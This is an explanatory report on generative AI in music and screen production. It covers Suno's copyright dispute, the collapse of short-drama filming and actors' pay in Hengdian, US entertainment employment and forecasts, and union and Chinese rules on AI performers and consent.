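Training without permission may also deprive musicians of licence fees. Suno's licensing deals show that developers can pay and still run a business, which weakens any claim that licensing is impractical. However, the argument about lost fees is partly circular, because musicians lose a fee only if the law entitles them to one.

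Suno argues that its training was fair use, a US rule that allows some copying without permission or payment. Courts consider, among other things, the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. In PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (2026), the company admits training its program on millions of recordings, but says the purpose was to derive statistical information from them. The argument resembles a common defence of human musicians, who learn a style from other people's records without owing money for it. Copyright protects particular songs and recordings, but not genres such as the blues.

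But musicians usually pay for the records or hear them through a service that does. Suno admits taking audio from YouTube with the downloading program YT-DLP. The labels say this broke a separate law against bypassing technical protections, so Suno could win on fair use and still lose on how it obtained the music. Suno disputes whether that law covers the kind of protection YouTube uses. It also accuses the labels of using their copyrights to extend an unlawful monopoly. That complaint has some force, whatever its legal merits, because small developers would have difficulty getting licences.

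Lawmakers could require AI developers to pay for training data without letting rights holders refuse. US law already lets musicians record their own version of a released song if they pay a set royalty, and a similar licence for training would help small developers compete with Suno. It would also take away the choice that Grainge demands for artists, including those who don't want their music used for training at any price.

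## Who loses work when films, series and songs are made with AI?

Licence fees may go to some of the musicians whose recordings trained a song generator, but not to the extras and camera assistants whom producers no longer hire. The best-documented losses are in China. In Hengdian, the country's largest studio town, the number of working short-drama crews fell by about two-thirds in a year. Actors and camera crews suffered most, while some editors and complete newcomers gained.

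### How cheaper production changes employment

Making a drama involves many tasks, such as acting, lighting and editing. AI takes over some of them, so each title needs less labour. It also makes titles cheaper, so producers make more of them. They then need more people for the tasks that remain and for new ones, such as writing prompts and choosing among clips. The total effect on what workers earn is

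labour income after ÷ labour income before = growth in output × (new cost per title ÷ old cost) × (new labour share ÷ old labour share).

Suppose producers film 100 short dramas a year at 500,000 yuan each. If AI cuts the cost of each drama by 90% and they make 1,000 a year instead, they still spend 50 million yuan a year, but different people receive it. The example leaves out rent and equipment.

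| Who receives the money | 100 live-action dramas (million yuan) | 1,000 AI dramas (million yuan) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Performers | 20 | 0 |
| Camera, lighting and set crews | 20 | 0 |
| Writers, editors and AI operators | 10 | 25 |
| Computing companies | 0 | 25 |

Labour income halves (10 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5). Output would have to grow twentyfold to restore it to 50 million yuan, and even then actors would earn nothing unless they learned the new jobs.

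The split is hypothetical, but it resembles what producers describe. Zhang Pengfei, a partner in the Zhengzhou production company Chengfeng Polang, gives the example of an AI drama that costs 30,000 yuan in computing and 30,000 yuan in labour, 虎嗅网 reports. In live-action dramas, the leading actors' fees reached 40% to 50% of some budgets, according to Yicai.

### Why AI works can cost jobs even if few people pay for them

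Actors in a live-action drama get paid before anyone sees it, even if it flops. In 2023 and 2024 some Chinese platforms released 200 to 500 dramas a month and expected one or two hits to cover the cost of the rest, so most of the work was in dramas that failed. If an AI flop replaces a live-action one, the cast loses a week's wages, even though viewers hardly notice the change. The 98.7% of AI dramas that miss DataEye's break-even benchmark can therefore displace a lot of labour.

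The option of using AI also weakens the bargaining position of people who keep their jobs. An actor's fee depends partly on what the producer would do if the actor refused it, and the producer now has a cheap alternative. AI studios face the same pressure from the platforms that buy their dramas. Zhang says a platform can look up the price of computing and estimate the wages, so it will ask a studio to make a 60,000-yuan drama for 55,000.

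Productions with human stars can also cut minor jobs. A company in Hangzhou films its actors for five or six days and then spends 15 to 30 days adding AI material, which saves nearly 60% of the cost of effects and locations, according to 央广网's *AI微短剧占比达95%！从横店遇冷看产业变局* (2026). The stars keep their parts while people who build sets or make effects lose work, and this can happen even if audiences don't want to watch synthetic actors.

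### How much shooting has stopped?

Every available count shows a fall, though they measure different things.

| What was counted | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short-drama crews shooting each week at Hengdian's studios (Caixin) | Nearly 60, October 2025 | About 20, October 2026 | –67% |
| Short-drama crews shooting in Hengdian (Sina Finance) | 150, August 2025 | 33, May 2026 | –78% |
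| New short-drama crews in Hengdian, monthly average (Yicai) | 335, all of 2025 | 300, January–May 2026 | –10% |
| New live-action dramas on Douyin each month (Yicai, from DataEye) | 5,161, February 2026 | Over 1,000, June 2026 | Up to –80% |

Caixin's figures are the best of the four because they come from the studio company and cover the same month in both years. Sina Finance compares August with May, so some of its larger fall could be seasonal. A director in Hengdian told Yicai he thought the number of crews had dropped by 60% to 70%, which is close to Caixin's figure.

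The monthly average of new crews comes from two totals that Yicai reports for Hengdian, 4,016 for 2025 and 1,499 for the first five months of 2026. Yicai also says the second total was at least 50% lower than a year earlier, which is doubtful. It would mean that Hengdian hosted about 3,000 new crews in the first five months of 2025 and only about 1,000 in the other seven, when the boom was at its height. The small fall in the monthly average is misleading too, because work collapsed only after the Chinese New Year holiday in February, and a busy January would hide much of the collapse.

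Los Angeles, where companies film short dramas for foreign apps, seems to have had a similar fall. According to 虎嗅网, a producer called Fancy says 30 to 40 crews were shooting there each month in 2024 and 2025, but only eight in a good month in 2026. This is one person's impression, but Fancy's own company shows how the work can disappear. It moved some directors and its AI production to China and kept the investors and the writers who adapt scripts in the United States.

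### What happened to actors' pay

Junlin, a 24-year-old actor in Hengdian, worked seven days in June 2026, down from about 25 a month in the spring, according to CNN's *Quiet on set. How AI transformed China’s microdrama scene* (2026). Another actor, Oksana, says many of the companies that used to hire her no longer film people at all. According to ChinaTechNews' *AI micro dramas turn China's entertainment industry on its head* (2026), she also admits she is "obsessed" with AI dramas and falls asleep listening to them.

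Day rates have fallen as well:

| Role | Earlier day rate (yuan) | 2026 day rate (yuan) | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Top short-drama actors | 50,000–100,000 | About 10,000 | 虎嗅网 |
| One short-drama director | 5,000–6,000 | 2,000–3,000 | Yicai |
| Some ordinary actors | 1,500 | 800 | 虎嗅网 |
| Extras with a small featured part | 600 | 300 | 央广网 |

The first row needs some caution because the article in 虎嗅网 describes the fall as nearly 50%, but its own figures imply 80% to 90%. The state broadcaster CCTV reported that by July pay had fallen by more than half for leading actors and by more than 80% for mid-ranking actors, according to Chen (2026), in *Out-of-work Chinese actors turn to theme parks as immersive characters*.

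Losses that large are plausible because actors are working fewer days and earning less per day. An actor who worked 25 days a month at 1,500 yuan a day earned 37,500 yuan. Working five days at 800 yuan a day, the same actor would earn 4,000 yuan, 89% less.

The lost jobs were often bad ones. Actors and crew told CNN that 18- to 20-hour days were standard during the boom. Extras could earn as little as 10 yuan an hour, which one former actor said was less than the rent for some of the animals on set. Zhang Xiaoming, an actor in Hengdian who now also runs a photo studio, told Caixin that he was once so tired after a night shoot that he rode his electric bike into a road barrier. But losing a bad job still leaves someone worse off unless a better one is available, and several out-of-work actors have become delivery drivers or street vendors.

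Companies have also cut permanent staff and contracted actors. Deyu, a Hengdian company that made more than 400 live-action dramas in 2025, went from over 200 employees to about 30. Another large company released more than 100 of the roughly 200 actors it had signed the year before. Yet brands signed more than 40 deals with short-drama actors in the first five months of 2026, nearly twice as many as in all of 2025. A few famous actors can earn more from advertising while unknown ones lose their main income.

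### Why the number of titles is a poor measure of work

Official release figures don't show a fall in the number of live-action dramas. The regulator's count is consistent with about 33,000 of them in the first ten months of 2026, roughly the total it implies for dramas of every kind in 2025. The industry association's count for 2026 is much higher.

These comparisons could easily hide a fall, because the regulator's 2025 total is probably incomplete. Releases also lag behind shooting. Liu Zun, head of DataEye's research institute, told Yicai that some of the live-action dramas released in April and May came from companies' existing stock.

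A title can also need much less work than before. The number of days worked is

titles × shooting days per title × people on set.

Zhang Pengfei says a drama used to take seven or eight days to film. Deyu now makes some dramas for a fixed price of 180,000 yuan, earning a small profit if filming takes two days and none if it takes three. If the average shoot fell from seven and a half days to two and a half, two-thirds of the filming work would disappear even if the number of titles and the size of the crew stayed the same.

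Crews were already shrinking before AI. A lighting technician with ten years' experience told 虎嗅网 that he used to lead up to 12 people on outdoor shoots for online videos and now usually takes three. Work was also unevenly spread. He had worked 15 of the first 17 days of September, while some of his colleagues couldn't find eight days in a month.

Release counts can't show whether total employment has fallen, either. Suppose a live-action drama needs 50 people for five days, or 250 days of work, while an AI drama needs six people for a week, or 42 days of work. Output would have to rise about sixfold to keep total work the same. Estimates of how much output grew in 2026 range from 3.6 times to 17 times, so total work could have either fallen or greatly increased.

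### Is AI responsible, or did a boom end?

Live-action drama was in trouble for reasons other than AI, including rising costs. Zhang Pengfei says a typical production cost about 200,000 yuan in the early days and later cost between 1.2 million and 1.5 million. One ordinary actor quoted 8,000 yuan a day and, a week later, asked for 16,000 after appearing in a hit.

Then the platforms reduced their payments. A drama with a popularity score of 50 million on Hongguo used to earn its maker 1 million to 1.5 million yuan. In the February 2026 statements, a similar drama earned 400,000 to 600,000. Zhang's partners began calling at two in the morning to stop every project without a signed contract. One of his company's dramas became the third most popular in the country but did not recover its cost of more than 1.4 million yuan in the first month. By April, his orders for live-action dramas had fallen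 from more than 20 a month to about ten.

Yin Jiaxuan, a short-drama actor, blames falling investment and changes in platform policy as well as AI (Jiang, 2026, *China reiterates support for live-action micro-dramas, vows to regulate AI productions*). Liu thinks AI sped up an adjustment that rising costs had made necessary.

AI may have helped cause the payment cuts, because a platform that can fill its app with cheap AI dramas has less need to pay well for expensive ones. The timing fits this explanation. Chengfeng Polang lost money on its first AI drama, which it began in December 2025, but its third earned four times what it cost. By early April, about 90% of its staff were working on AI dramas. Live-action became less profitable and AI more profitable within the same few months, so it is impossible to say how much of the damage each change did.

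The comparison year also matters, because the fall in 2026 followed a sharp rise in 2025. Hengdian hosted 4,016 new crews in 2025, 237.5% more than the year before, which implies about 1,190 in 2024. It hosted more than that in the first five months of 2026. Many of the people who lost work in 2026 had jobs that hardly existed two years earlier. That makes the fall less surprising, but no less hard on actors who moved to Hengdian in 2025.

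The studio town is trying to win crews back. On 23 October it stopped charging for outdoor locations and for more than 130 indoor studios, Caixin reports. On the same day it announced a platform for AI production with Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business. ByteDance has also increased its bonuses for live-action dramas by up to 100,000 yuan per title, which suggests that it still needs human actors.

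### Who can move into AI production?

Editors seem to adapt most easily. Staff at a studio complex in Zhengzhou told 虎嗅网 that editors are used to sitting at a computer and know which shots a scene needs. Experienced editors also save money because they generate only the missing shots, while beginners often regenerate a whole passage.

The same complex sent a camera team of 20 or 30 people to an office to try making AI dramas, but they soon went back. They complained of waiting five to ten minutes for each clip, then waiting again if they had forgotten to mention the light in a character's eyes. On set, they could have filmed two or three episodes in the time it took to make less than one with AI. The complex has since given up on its AI team, but still rents out cameras and crews for advertisements, university films and television shows.

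Some specialists have successfully moved into AI production without wanting to. Chen Hao spent nearly ten years learning visual effects software and now helps Qidian Interactive build its AI drama system. "I don't like AI, but I was forced to use it," he told Sixth Tone. He had found that one click could sometimes produce something better than two or three days of his own work. The company also employs a lighting artist with almost two decades of experience in film. It wants every employee to be able to make a drama alone, so it may later need fewer of the specialists whose knowledge it relies on now.

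Many of the new jobs go to people who never worked in film. Chengfeng Polang uses teams of five or six, and many of its staff have just left vocational college. A Yan, the office worker who began making AI videos in April 2026, earns several times as much from them as from his office job, according to 闫. When he tried to resign, his boss persuaded him to stay on flexible hours and has since started learning AI tools.

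Three people made *The Inverse Zone*, a mystery series about monsters, for 4,000 to 5,000 yuan per ordinary episode. One of them, Hu Hai, studied directing but says small teams had little chance of making ambitious live-action work (Li and Li, 2026, *AI opens new creative doors, raises new concerns across China’s screen industry*). Without AI, his team would probably have kept making short comedy videos, so no actor lost a part in the series. But it does compete with live-action dramas for viewers and for the platforms' money.

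CCTV reported that demand for AI-assisted video editors in June was 179% higher than a year earlier. The starting number is unknown and probably small, so this increase can't show whether the new jobs make up for the lost ones. The success stories are also a biased sample, since reporters rarely interview people whose AI dramas failed to find an audience.

Cheap production doesn't guarantee a living even for experienced producers. Fancy can make an AI drama for 30,000 to 50,000 yuan, compared with at least $200,000 for a live-action one. But some platforms have stopped buying from outside companies, and others that used to pay 30,000 to 50,000 yuan for such a drama now pay only 10,000 to 20,000, so most of the saving goes to the platforms.

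Actors have fewer ways to use their skills in AI production. Some now play characters at tourist attractions. Luo Xinyuan, 21, has played a martial-arts heroine at Hengdian since May. She told Chen she feels more secure than when she was always worrying about the next part, although she works nearly 13 hours a day in the busy season.

Hengdian also sells tourists the chance to star in their own short drama, with a professional director, for 388 yuan. On the busiest day of the October holiday it had 70 to 80 bookings. Eighty bookings would bring in about 31,000 yuan, a sixth of the budget of one of Deyu's cheapest dramas.

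### What can US employment figures show?

American film and television workers lost many jobs before AI could replace a film shoot. Los Angeles County had about 142,000 film industry jobs at the end of 2022 and about 100,000 two years later, according to official labour statistics. FilmLA, which coordinates filming permits there, counted about 36,800 shooting days in 2022, 24,900 in 2023 and 23,500 in 2024. Video models that could generate a scene with usable dialogue arrived only in 2025.

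The largest fall came in 2023, when writers went on strike for 148 days and actors for 118. Shooting did not recover in 2024, even though the strikes had ended. By then streaming companies had stopped ordering as many series to attract subscribers. The television network FX counted 599 scripted American series in 2022 and 516 in 2023. Tax incentives also drew productions to Britain, Canada and other countries, which moves jobs abroad without reducing the number of films.

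AI may still have taken work from people in the same period, especially in tasks that don't need a camera, such as concept art, dubbing and simple visual effects. Total employment is too crude to show this. A better test would compare jobs that AI can do with jobs it can't, in the same city and years. If concept artists lost much more work than the electricians on film sets, strikes and foreign tax breaks would poorly explain the difference, since they hurt both groups. The stock-image study used this kind of comparison to estimate how much artists working without AI had lost.

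### The 2024 forecasts

In January 2024 the consultancy CVL Economics forecast that generative AI would disrupt about 204,000 American entertainment jobs within three years. It based this on a survey of 300 business leaders, which the Animation Guild and other artists' groups had commissioned. The three years are almost over, but the forecast is hard to check because a "disrupted" job may have disappeared or only changed. The fall in entertainment work in Los Angeles is not good evidence for it either, because most of that fall happened too early and for other reasons.

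CVL's respondents were right that companies would adopt the technology quickly, as Netflix's production partners did. Executives who correctly predict that they will use a new tool can still misjudge how many people they will need, especially if they also produce more with it.

CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for creators, forecast in December 2024 that AI would put 24% of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028, and 21% of the revenue of film and television writers and directors. It also forecast that AI-generated music would take about 20% of streaming revenue and 60% of the revenue of music libraries, which supply tracks for videos and advertisements.

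The forecast that AI music will reach a 20% share of streaming royalties in 2028 looks much too high. Its share of Spotify's royalties was about 0.3% in early 2026 and would have to grow almost 70-fold, while several streaming services now restrict AI songs. The forecast for music libraries is more plausible, because background music is as easy to replace as stock images. Losses to the composers of library music won't appear in streaming figures.

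### What the American unions have won

Contracts can change whether AI saves an employer money. The 2023 agreement between the Writers Guild of America and the studios prevents a studio from treating AI text as a writer's source material. Without that rule, a studio could have a chatbot write a poor first draft and then hire a person at the lower rate for a rewrite. The agreement doesn't ban AI, but studios have to tell writers when they give them AI-generated material, and they can't require writers to use AI.

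In the same year, SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, won rules on digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of real performers. A studio needs the actor's consent. If it makes a replica during a production and uses it for extra scenes in the same film, it has to pay for the days the actor would have worked. If a scene would take an actor three days at $1,200 a day, the studio owes $3,600 whether it films the actor or uses the replica, so it saves nothing on the actor's wage. It may still save on the location and the crew, and the contract does not compensate the crew.

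A wholly invented performer has no real person behind it to give consent or be paid. In September 2025 Eline Van der Velden, the creator of the AI-generated "actress" Tilly Norwood, said talent agencies were interested in representing it. SAG-AFTRA objected that the character came from a program trained on real performers' work without permission or payment. Van der Velden described the character as a piece of art, comparable to animation or puppetry, and denied that it was meant to replace anyone.

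The dispute led to proposals for a "Tilly tax", a charge that producers would pay whenever they used a synthetic performer. If a part would take a human ten days at $1,200 a day, or $12,000, and generating it costs $1,000, a $5,000 charge would still leave the producer $6,000 better off using AI. The charge would have to reach $11,000 to cancel the saving on wages, and go higher to cancel the savings on costumes, travel and make-up. A smaller charge could raise money for pensions or training, but it wouldn't keep many parts for human actors.

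Actors ratified a new contract on 4 June 2026 that their leaders say protects against synthetic performers (Dalton, 2026, *Actors’ union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*). The writers had approved theirs in April. The actors’ contract received 91.42% of the votes (SAG-AFTRA, 2026, *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension*). Only about 19% of eligible members voted, so about 17% of eligible members approved the deal. SAG-AFTRA members have also ratified new contracts for television animation (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*).

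These contracts run for four years instead of the usual three. The studios proposed the longer term for stability, and SAG-AFTRA says it agreed only after they made the extra year worthwhile. The longer term is also a risk for the union, which may have to work until 2030 under rules written for the AI of 2026. Hengdian's short-drama business changed completely in less than a year between 2025 and 2026.

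Producers reasonably object that high charges and strict rules bind only the companies that sign the contracts. If a studio in Los Angeles pays $12,000 for a synthetic performer and one in Wuxi pays nothing, the work may move to Wuxi. Some AI productions also don't replace anybody. Bona had already shelved its live-action *Sanxingdui* when it made the AI version, so a charge for each synthetic character would have penalised it for parts no actor was going to get.

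The unions can reply that this argument applies to any minimum wage, and that without common rules each actor would have to bargain alone. It is also hard to know which roles would have gone to people, since every producer has an incentive to say that a live-action version was never possible. *Screen Time*, a short drama with human actors by the American actor and producer Issa Rae, suggests that such dramas can be made under union rules. It used union labour and had more than 150 million plays, 虎嗅网 reports. But TikTok helped to fund it, so those plays don't show that it could have paid for itself.

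### China's consent rules

Chinese producers need explicit consent to use a person's face or voice in AI content, according to Xinhua. 陈 reports that the regulator expects platforms to enforce this and had them penalise more than 1,200 accounts for breaking various content rules in the first eight months of 2026.

A rule requiring consent does little to protect people who have no power to bargain. 央广网 found companies paying between 100 and 1,500 yuan for permanent rights to a person's likeness, which they add to a library of digital characters. The highest price equals one day's pay for an ordinary short-drama actor in 2025. If the company uses a 1,500-yuan likeness in 100 dramas, it pays 15 yuan per drama. Someone who hasn't worked for two months may accept these terms, and the company has then complied with the rule.

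Stars can do much better from licensing their likenesses. Li and Li write that the Taiwanese actress Joey Wong has reportedly licensed her younger likeness for AI productions. Yin Jiaxuan says he would consider licensing his. The cultural researcher Zhang Peng wants clearer rules on what a licence covers, how long it lasts and how the parties share the revenue. A time limit would mostly help actors whose faces later became more valuable, while a minimum payment per drama would help unknown actors sooner. Neither would help much if producers used AI-generated faces instead of licensing real ones.
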